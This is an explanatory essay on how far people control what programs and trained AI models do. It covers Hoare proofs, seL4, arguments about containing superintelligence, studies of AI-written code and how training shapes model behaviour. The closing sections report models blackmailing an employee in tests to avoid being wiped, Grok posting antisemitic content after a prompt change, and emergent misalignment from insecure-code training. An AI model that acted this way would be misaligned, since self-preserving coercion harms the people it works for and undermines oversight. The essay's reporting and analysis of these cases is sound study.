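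Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described a machine with 5,372 states that stops only if the hypothesis is false. It tests an inequality that holds for every positive whole number *n* exactly if the hypothesis is true:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(*n*) − *n*²/2)² < 36*n*³

Here δ(*n*) is a whole number formed by multiplying together primes smaller than *n*, many of them repeatedly. For *n* = 1 it is 1, so the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 36. The machine then moves on to 2, and it stops only if it reaches an *n* for which the left side is not smaller. Watching the machine to see whether it stops would be hopeless, because by *n* = 100, δ(*n*) has about 2,000 digits, and the machine has to add up a fraction for every whole number up to it.

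Smaller machines soon followed. On 30 May 2016, Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* a 744-state machine, his joint work with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear. In *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science*, Matiyasevich (2018) gave a version with only 128 instructions for a different kind of idealized computer. According to bbchallenge, Google DeepMind had a 95-state Turing machine by October 2026.

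For ten years, anyone could read the complete text of the 744-state machine, but nobody knew whether it would ever stop. Each of its 1,488 rules is as clear as "write 1, move left, go to state 12". Yedidia and Aaronson observe that mathematicians and computer scientists expect to be able to work out what an algorithm will do "if given enough time to stare at it". Working out whether this machine stops would have meant solving a problem that had been open since 1859.

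On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which AI models from Anthropic had produced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the 744-state machine never stops. This was already true in 2016, but people did not know it until the proof.

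This had happened once before. bbchallenge lists a machine from James Randels's 1965 dissertation that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of the theorem showed that the machine never stops. Aaronson remarked in 2016 that if anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a one-state machine that loops would "encode" it just as well. The 744-state machine and the one-state loop have very different texts, but nobody could tell until November 2026 that both run forever.

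A proof about prime numbers applies to a machine only if the machine tests the right inequality. That is a separate claim about the machine's text, and it needs its own argument. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports that someone has used Lean to verify the construction of a 25-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

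Yedidia and Aaronson's paper takes its title from a harder case, a machine they built with 7,910 states. As far as anyone knows, it runs forever, but nobody can prove that from ZFC, the list of axioms for set theory on which most of modern mathematics rests. Later machines work more directly, deriving one consequence of the axioms after another and stopping at the first contradiction. The smallest on bbchallenge's list has 215 states. If the axioms are consistent, such a machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms, because Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't be used to prove their own consistency. Mathematicians could prove it from stronger axioms, but they would then have to trust those.

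Even for some individual program texts, the usual tools of mathematics aren't enough to determine what the machine will do. But programmers have to make a special effort to write such a text.

### Dijkstra's advice and Hoare's triples

Most programmers would be content to understand the programs they need, and Dijkstra attacked the GO TO instruction in 1968 to make this easier. He wanted to "shorten the conceptual gap between static program and dynamic process" (quoted in Chun). GO TO widens the gap because it lets the machine jump to a line from anywhere in the text. A reader who wants to know what is true at that line has to consider every place the machine might have come from.

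Step 4 of the square-root program is a jump of this kind. Without it, and with the last line repaired, the text might read:

1. Let R be 1.
2. Repeat these two lines until V is within 0.001 of zero: replace R by the average of R and X/R, then let V be X minus R squared.
3. Print R.

The machine does the same things as before. But readers can now see at a glance that it reaches the last line only by finishing the loop, and that V must then be within 0.001 of zero, however many passes it took. In Minsky's version, they would first have to check that no other line jumps to the end. This check takes a moment in a program of five lines but could take weeks in one of fifty thousand.

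In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra predicted that, before the end of the decade, clearer programs would let programmers use only a few percent of the labour to build systems that then strained their abilities, and that those systems would be virtually free of bugs. He expected programmers to save this labour by avoiding errors, since they spent so much of their time looking for them.

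The British computer scientist Tony Hoare supplied a way to turn this kind of reading into proof, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He attached a statement to the beginning of a piece of program text and another to its end. In today's notation, a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} S {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P is true when the machine starts S, and the machine finishes S, then Q is true at that point. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of instruction, so a person can build a triple for a whole program from the triples for its lines.

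Here is the argument for the square-root program, with exact arithmetic:

1. {any X and R} let V be X minus R squared {V = X − R²}. The line changes V and leaves X and R alone, so the equation holds afterwards whatever happened before.
2. This line is the last one in the loop. So each time the machine tests whether to leave the loop, V = X − R².
3. The machine leaves the loop only when V is between −0.001 and 0.001.
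4. Printing changes nothing. Therefore {any X} the whole program {X − R² is between −0.001 and 0.001}.

This proof covers every input and every number of passes, which no amount of testing could do, but it doesn't show that the loop ever ends, because Hoare's triples don't cover that. The proof never uses the line that averages R and X/R, which matters only for showing that the loop ends. If a programmer replaced that line with "let R be a random number", the same four steps would still work, because the loop would still end only when V was small enough. For X = −2 the program never finishes, so the triple is true for that input even though the program gives no answer.

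To get a guarantee worth having, a programmer has to prove separately that the program stops. For positive X, the earlier algebra does this.

### What the proof permits

Both proofs apply to X = 0.0001, for which the program prints 0.0323. The square of that number is within 0.001 of the input, as required, so the program is provably correct even though its answer is far too large.

The fault is in the specification, which would accept even zero for this input. A program that always printed zero would meet it for every X from 0 to 0.001. Whoever wrote "within 0.001" was probably thinking of larger inputs, such as 2.

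A better specification would require X − R² to be within 0.001 times X of zero, so that the permitted error shrinks with the input. An attempt to prove that the old text meets this specification fails at the loop's test, which is the faulty part. When the loop ends, V is known only to be within 0.001 of zero, which isn't enough when X is small. Using 0.001 times X in the test as well fixes this.

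But the repaired program never stops when X = 0. The permitted error is then zero, and each pass just halves R, giving 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, without ever reaching zero. The old program stopped after five passes and printed a poor answer, 0.03125. The new triple is still true for zero, because it only covers runs that finish. A programmer who proves that the loop ends will notice the problem, since the proof needs X to be positive. Someone then has to decide what the program should do with zero, because that can't be settled by proof.

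In this example, mathematics could at least help to improve the specification. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a meeting on accidental nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith pointed to a deeper difficulty. He began with an incident from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should respond.

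Smith argued that every program depends on a model, a simplified picture of some part of the world. The early-warning system's model evidently included missiles but not the moon. A proof compares the program's text with its specification, and people write both in terms of the model. It can't compare the model with the world, because the world is not a formal object. Smith therefore thought "correct" was a misleading word, since such proofs establish that two descriptions agree.

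Fetzer's objection, three years later, concerned the gap between a proof and the machine that runs the program. Smith's concerned the gap between the specification and the world, which a perfect machine would not close. Even if the warning system had followed its specification flawlessly, it would still have reported the moon.

Proofs are still useful if Smith is right, because a specification can be much easier to check than a text. In the extreme case of the Riemann proof, no person will read all 17 million lines, but the hypothesis itself takes only a few. The Lean and Mathlib communities relied on number theorists and Lean experts who had vetted the hypothesis's wording, and used two independent tools to confirm that the huge file proves exactly that statement, after which computers could check the proof.

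The programs that check proofs need checking too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that during 2026 people found a number of them in Lean's own checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, and therefore that the 215-state machine never stops.

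### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

The seL4 kernel is an example from software that people use. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use the memory and the processor. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, reports a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C text, about 8,700 lines, follows its specification in every case. Among other things, this means that the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop.

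Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including developing reusable tools, and was about 200,000 lines long. It uncovered 144 faults in the C text after testing had found 16. But Dijkstra had hoped that reliable software would be cheaper to produce, and here the proof took about ten times as much work as the program.

Klein and colleagues did follow Dijkstra's broader advice to write only what they could reason about. They avoided several features of C, including its version of GO TO. They also restricted interrupts, the signals that devices such as disks and keyboards send to make the processor respond. Dijkstra had complained that these come at "unpredictable and irreproducible moments", which makes it very hard to picture what a program will do. The seL4 kernel mostly ignores interrupts while running and checks for them at a few chosen points.

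The team also stated that its proof assumed the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list for one type of processor by comparing the compiled instructions with the C text. The specification also doesn't cover timing, so the proof can't rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long things take.

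To know what the team proved, a reader has to read the specification, which is about 4,900 lines long. It is shorter than the C code and leaves out much of the detail, but it is far longer than the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, and a reader could overlook something important in it.

### Does undecidability make AI uncontrollable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors use the halting theorem to argue that people could never fully contain an AI far more intelligent than themselves. They imagine a containment program that inspects an AI program and its input, and lets it run only if it will not harm anyone. To prove that no such program can always be right, they take any program P and input I, and write another program that runs P on I and then does something harmful. If P itself is harmless, the new program harms people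 if and only if P stops on I. A perfect detector of harm could therefore tell whether any such P stops, which the halting theorem rules out.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. By the same reasoning, no program can correctly determine for every possible piece of accounting software whether it will do harm. Businesses can still use accounting software despite this limit.

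Developers have to judge only their own AI system, but that can be as hard as judging every possible program. Alfonseca and co-authors assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Such a system has a single text, but its input can contain any program, so predicting its behaviour on every input is as hard as predicting the behaviour of every program. An AI system that writes code and then runs it comes close to this description.

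A better reply is that containment can tolerate mistakes in one direction. A guard could let through only the systems that somebody has proved harmless and turn away the rest, including many that would have been fine. Turning away every system would be safe but useless. How much better people can do is a practical question that the halting theorem doesn't answer. Operators can also limit what the system runs. If they allow each program it starts at most one minute, they don't need to know whether that program would eventually have stopped by itself. They can also interrupt a system without having predicted that it would go wrong, as long as they notice in time. Wiener doubted that they would because machines are so fast, which is unrelated to undecidability.

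Gabriel de Melo and co-authors made the idea of admitting only proven systems a design principle in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept, based on Rice's theorem, that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But developers could start with a finite set of operations proved to meet the standard and combine them into an unlimited number of systems that also meet it. The guarantee would then come from how developers build the system rather than from inspecting it afterwards. De Melo and co-authors would also require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

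This is a good answer to the argument from undecidability, and seL4 is a small example of the approach. It works only for standards that still hold when developers combine parts that each meet them. If every operation keeps a temperature setting between 0 and 100 degrees, so does any sequence of them. But opening two valves may be disastrous even if opening either one alone is harmless. Raphael's question-answering program had the same problem, although each of its rules was sensible. Developers would also have to define harm precisely enough to prove things about it, and Smith's early-warning station shows how much a precise specification can leave out.

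Requiring every system to halt achieves less than the paper's title suggests. Wiener's bottle factory could have shut down on schedule after six months and still have bankrupted its owner by then. Today's language models mostly meet the requirement already. They do a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text they produce, and developers can cap the number of pieces, so every run ends. Neither theorem stops anyone from finding out what such a model will do with a particular input, because they can run it. Developers still can't foresee what it will do with every possible input. There are far too many to try, and nobody has found a way to analyze the weights that covers them all, as a few lines of algebra did for the square-root program.

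## What changes when an AI model writes the code?

A person can describe in ordinary English what a program should do, and a language model writes the code, runs it and repairs it if it fails. Wiener, Samuel, Minsky and Weizenbaum disagreed about how far programmers control what a machine does, but they all assumed that people had chosen the text of the program. Even in the program that Minsky said had no single programmer, people had typed every line.

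Suppose someone asks a model for a program that finds the square root of X. The request doesn't specify how accurate the answer must be, or what should happen if X is zero or negative. Minsky chose the 0.001 in step 4 himself, though it was a poor choice for small numbers. Here the model picks the number, and the person who asked may never find out what it is. They can still edit any character of the text, but they are unlikely to change a line they don't know exists.

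An AI model that writes code from an English request differs from a compiler because no rules settle what the request means. Programmers already leave the processor's instructions to a compiler and rarely read them, but the rules of C give a program a meaning (apart from the cases that the rules leave open), and people can use those rules to show that a compiler has made a mistake. Two models asked for a square-root program could write programs that treat zero differently without either having mistranslated the request.

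### How much of the code models write

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The newer figure counts lines that went into production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. People wrote only part of the remaining code, because other automatic tools produced some of it.

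Some engineers report higher shares for their own work. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. Statements like this can mislead people about a whole company. When Anthropic's chief executive had earlier endorsed a figure of 90 percent for many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at more like 50 percent. The share was also lower at larger companies. Google and Microsoft both reported that AI generated 25 to 30 percent of their new code, according to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

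These figures measure who typed the code. An engineer could in principle still read every line before approving it, but the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

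### Naur's dead programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main thing programmers produce is a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world, not the program's text. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, people who have a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

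Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B was highly motivated and had the full annotated text, long written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

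Naur lists three things that programmers with the theory can do and that no document can do for them:

- They can explain which part of the world each part of the text corresponds to, and what the program leaves out.
- They can explain why each part of the text is the way it is.
- When someone wants a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

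In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. By this definition, a program that a model wrote and nobody studied is dead from the start, even if it works well.

Naur held that the theory was "inextricably bound to human beings", though he didn't consider whether a machine could have it. His reason was that the theory depends on noticing similarities that nobody can state as rules, such as those between faces or tunes. This was a good reason in 1985, when people had to write a program's rules themselves. Trained systems now recognize faces without anyone writing rules for it, so his argument no longer excludes machines.

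The evidence on whether models have it is mixed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. But *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents can struggle to understand code. A count of errors also can't show whether Claude's fixes respected the program's structure or resembled group B's patches.

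A model that starts a new session usually has only the program's text and some notes, even if it wrote the program the day before. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documents alone. Claude's fixes suggest that he overstated this, at least if the aim is to make a program work better. But if only the model understands the program, people have to rely on it to tell them which changes are sensible.

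### Do developers understand code they produced with AI?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and half could ask a chatbot that could supply complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

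The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, and the group that worked by hand averaged about 65 percent. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports 67 percent for the second group in its summary, but 65 fits its chart and the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when a model writes the code. The AI group was not significantly faster.

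Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Weizenbaum would have expected this, because he calls programming a test of understanding in a passage from his 1976 book that Natalie quotes. Writers can hide a gap in their reasoning behind a word like "obviously", but a computer is "immune to the seductive influence of mere eloquence", so the program fails and the programmer finds the gap. He therefore doubted that programming in English would help with hard problems. A model now turns vague English into code by filling the gaps itself, and the person may not learn about them.

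The quiz tested what people had learned about Trio, not how well they understood their own programs. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that understanding more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 students build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Even those who approved the agent's changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average.

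The students then had to add features without the agent, which is close to Naur's test of whether a program is alive. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had started from better games. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent's users did worse than the others.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people each wrote one small Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. Both programs had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then secretly planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find the errors.

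| | Written by hand | Written with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write it | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

Using the chatbot saved people ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, but they missed 20 percent of the errors in the code they had written with it, compared with 11.5 percent in code they had written themselves. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." They still knew this code better than a stranger's, so people do learn something about a program by asking for it and fitting the answer into place.

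Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Oertel and colleagues mention a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and others that found no major difference in comprehension. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered questions about existing code equally well with and without AI. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a tool that attaches short explanations to code a model has just generated. Programmers who used it answered 90 percent of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65 percent for those who used an ordinary chatbot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a 211-person trial outside programming in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. Most of the gain went to people who had asked the assistant to explain things.

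These results are mostly consistent with each other if the effect of AI depends on whether people use it to explain code or to avoid thinking about it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four people who left all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then asked it about the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have done well anyway.

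Naur was writing about large programs that people maintain for years, and none of these tasks took more than an hour or so. *Echoes of AI* (2025) comes a little closer to those conditions. In an experiment with 151 participants, mostly professionals, developers extended programs that other people had written with or without AI. They worked about equally fast and wrote equally good code in both cases. This is reassuring about the quality of the text, but it doesn't contradict Naur, who would have expected newcomers to lack the theory either way.

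### Writing the specification instead

People may not need to understand a program's text if they have a proof that it does what they want. Proofs like the seL4 kernel's have been too expensive for most projects, but in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring them into mainstream software engineering. A person would write a formal specification, and a model would write the program and the proof. A separate program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model. The specification would also provide a standard for judging the program, which an English request lacks. If it defines how to handle zero, a program that handles zero differently will fail the check.

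In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary language models on thousands of small tasks, most of them a single function. They gave each model a formal specification with blanks for the program and the proof that it meets the specification, ran a checker on the answer, and returned any error messages so the model could try again. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, and 44 percent in Verus, which works similarly. It was 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof.

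Models have since managed much larger programs. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write 43 programs, each consisting of several modules, and prove them correct. The best agent met every specification for 27. Lean (2026) reports that an AI system translated zlib, a data compression library, from C into Lean and proved the result correct. The theorem, which fits in a few lines, is that compressing any data within the size limit and then decompressing it gives the same data back.

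This guarantee is useful, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of programs that did nothing would also satisfy it by returning the data unchanged. Someone has to notice such omissions, because a proof checker can't detect them.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the specification matters, using 500 real problems from existing software. In one, a plotting library drew histograms with part of the graph cut off. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and at least one point to touch each side. The second requirement rules out frames that are larger than the graph needs.

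When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification, it solved 95 percent of the problems, up from 85 percent without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

The three groups of researchers checked the specifications for their own experiments in different ways.

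| Experiment | Who checked the specifications | Faults the checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | A language model compared translated specifications with the originals, and people inspected a random sample | A handful that trivial programs could satisfy |
| Ye and colleagues | People reviewed every one, and AI agents could then prove that a specification was impossible to meet | Several errors in specifications or sample programs that the human reviewers had missed |
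| Ma and colleagues | Automatic tests, and AI auditors that searched for counterexamples | Any specification with a counterexample went back for revision |

AI can therefore help with the checking, but it needs something to check against. Ma and colleagues had correct solutions that people had already written, which someone commissioning a new program would not have. They also accept that nothing can guarantee a formal specification matches what a person meant in English, which was Smith's point about the early-warning station. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, likewise leaves some faults to tests and to people who review the specifications.

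Even so, this approach could give people back much of the control they lose by not writing the text. Naur advised the new owners of a dead program to throw its text away and solve the problem afresh. That took a lot of work in 1985, but it would take little if a model could write a new text and prove it correct overnight. The owners wouldn't need to know why each line is there, but they would still need the part of Naur's theory that relates the program to the world. Without it, they couldn't write the specification or tell when it had gone out of date.

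Few people work this way yet. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000, and which can compile the Linux operating system. CompCert had shown years earlier that people can specify a C compiler and prove it correct, but nobody was doing this for Anthropic's compiler when de Moura wrote about it in February 2026.

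## How far do developers control what a trained AI system does?

Anthropic's C compiler was written by a language model, but it is an ordinary program, so an engineer could search its 100,000 lines for the one that causes a mistake. The model's own behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training program adjusted and nobody chose individually. Nobody decided what each weight would stand for either. Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its own numbers, but Samuel had decided beforehand that one would stand for command of the board and another for mobility.

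The developers of a language model still write and choose a great deal.

| What developers write or choose | What it is | When it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A program that adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples | During training |
| Data | Text for the model to imitate, from web pages to specially written conversations | During training |
| Reward rules | A way of scoring the model's answers, often with the help of another model | During training |
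| Statement of desired conduct | A document in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec | Only through the data, rewards and prompts that developers base on it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | During every run |

### How training turns text into weights

A model with a single weight is enough to show the principle. Suppose it completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with either "Canberra" or "Sydney". If the weight is *w*, the model picks Canberra with probability

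*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ).

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, which sets the probability *p* that it names Canberra rather than Sydney. The training code adds 1 − *p* to *w* if the next example ends in "Canberra" and subtracts *p* from *w* if it ends in "Sydney". Starting from a *w* of 0, where *p* is 50 percent, three examples that end in "Canberra" raise *p* to 62, 71 and then 76 percent. Three that end in "Sydney" instead lower it to 38, 29 and then 24 percent. The code is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which city the model will name.

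Engineers call this kind of adjustment gradient descent, and they apply it to billions of weights at once. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several stages of training for Anthropic's model Claude. In outline, they go like this:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue any kind of document, including a story about a murderous robot.
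2. Developers continue this training on documents that another model wrote about how Claude behaves.
3. They train the model on sample conversations, so that it responds as an assistant.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training code makes high-scoring attempts more likely.
5. Developers stop adjusting the weights and release the model. On each run, a separate program combines the weights with the system prompt and the conversation, calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one and repeats.

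The weights, the prompt, the conversation, the machine and the random numbers used in picking words together determine the answer. But neither program explains a particular answer. The one that runs the model does the same kinds of multiplication and addition whether the answer is true or false. When Minsky's program gives 0.0323 as a square root, a reader can trace the error to the 0.001 in step 4. When the one-weight model answers "Sydney", the error comes from the data, and no line of code is at fault. In a real model, each example changes a great many weights, each of which reflects a great many examples. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the insides of models, says in its introduction to the subject that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

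Anthropic's constitution specifies how Claude should act and explains why. The company also uses it to produce training data. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user needs difficult advice. Claude then drafted an answer to each and rewrote it to fit the relevant section. The rewritten answers went into the dataset.

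Anthropic's constitution reaches the new weights through examples that an earlier model wrote after reading it, and no machine executes it as it would a program. CompCert comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of C programs when it compiles them. Nobody has such a proof for training, so Anthropic has to test how much of the constitution the model learned. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and behaved better in a test of blackmail, so they had not merely memorized it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

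### Sixteen hours of Grok

The system prompt resembles a program's text more than anything else in the table does. Developers write all of it and can change it in minutes. But its effects can be hard to foresee, as xAI found in July 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that handles Grok's instructions. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

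xAI blamed three of the instructions. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it. The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, and a new employee given the same instructions would have known that the company didn't want Nazi propaganda. In xAI's account, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The effect of three English sentences therefore depended on Grok's weights and on posts that strangers had written.

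xAI couldn't identify the lines responsible just by reading the instructions. It ran experiments and what it called ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. Weizenbaum's compulsive programmers had to investigate their patched systems in the same way. xAI had an interest in blaming a few stray lines, and it didn't explain in its statement why Grok's weights made Nazi rhetoric a likely response to a request to be engaging. But the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard its own product was to predict.

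The incident still had effects after the repair. Willison (2025), a weblog by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes a later xAI statement that when users asked the model Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. When users asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, had said on the topic. xAI adjusted the prompts again. The company could rewrite its instructions to Grok at any time, but Grok's old output was now on other people's web pages and could become input for the model.

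### A reward that spread

Rewards can also have unforeseen effects, which take longer to undo because they are in the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI let ChatGPT's users choose among several personalities, including one called Nerdy, and trained its models with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company later checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

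Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. When OpenAI investigated a later increase, it found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of the word. On average, Nerdy responses used it about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The reward explains why mentions of goblins became more common in answers with the Nerdy prompt, although nobody at OpenAI had intended that effect. But during training, they also became more common in answers without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion, even though the reward applied only with it.

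A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show how rewarding a behavior in one kind of answer can also change another kind. Suppose the model mentions a goblin with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score *s* is *a* in an ordinary answer and *a* + *b* in a Nerdy one. Developers reward goblins only in Nerdy answers. Since *a* and *b* contribute equally to the Nerdy score, the training code raises both by the same amount, and the increase in *a* makes goblins more likely in ordinary answers too.

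| | *a* | *b* | Chance of a goblin, Nerdy | Chance of a goblin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After training | −3 | 1 | 11.9% | 4.7% |

The model now mentions goblins more than twice as often in ordinary answers, even though the training included no such answers. To limit goblins to the Nerdy personality, developers would also have to train on ordinary answers and penalize mentions of goblins there.

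The same arithmetic shows how training can fail to affect a behaviour. If the model has a third weight, *c*, that counts only when it uses tools such as email, and no training example involves tools, then *c* never affects a score and the training code never changes it. When developers leave a situation out of training, training can therefore affect the model's behaviour there only through the weights that situation shares with the training examples. In a real model, nobody knows beforehand how much two situations share.

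OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of goblins out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed the goblins at once. The company added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt. The habit is still in the weights, so users who want the goblins back can run a command OpenAI published that deletes the instruction.

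### Bad examples and good reasons

Jan Betley and co-authors (2025) found a more serious kind of spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to respond to general requests in toxic ways. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model.

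Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The second comparison is more informative because the code was insecure in both cases and only the implied character of the assistant differed. An assistant that shows a student a security flaw is not behaving badly, as it would be if it slipped one into a user's program. The narrow examples seem to have shifted the general character the model plays, although a developer who read them beforehand would have found only code.

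Kutasov and colleagues studied the opposite problem, how to make good behaviour spread. They used fictional tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in tests like this.

The researchers considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded the misconduct, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it taught the model little about how to act as an agent. They think that in situations this training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a good deal of science fiction about AI. The misconduct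 rate was higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

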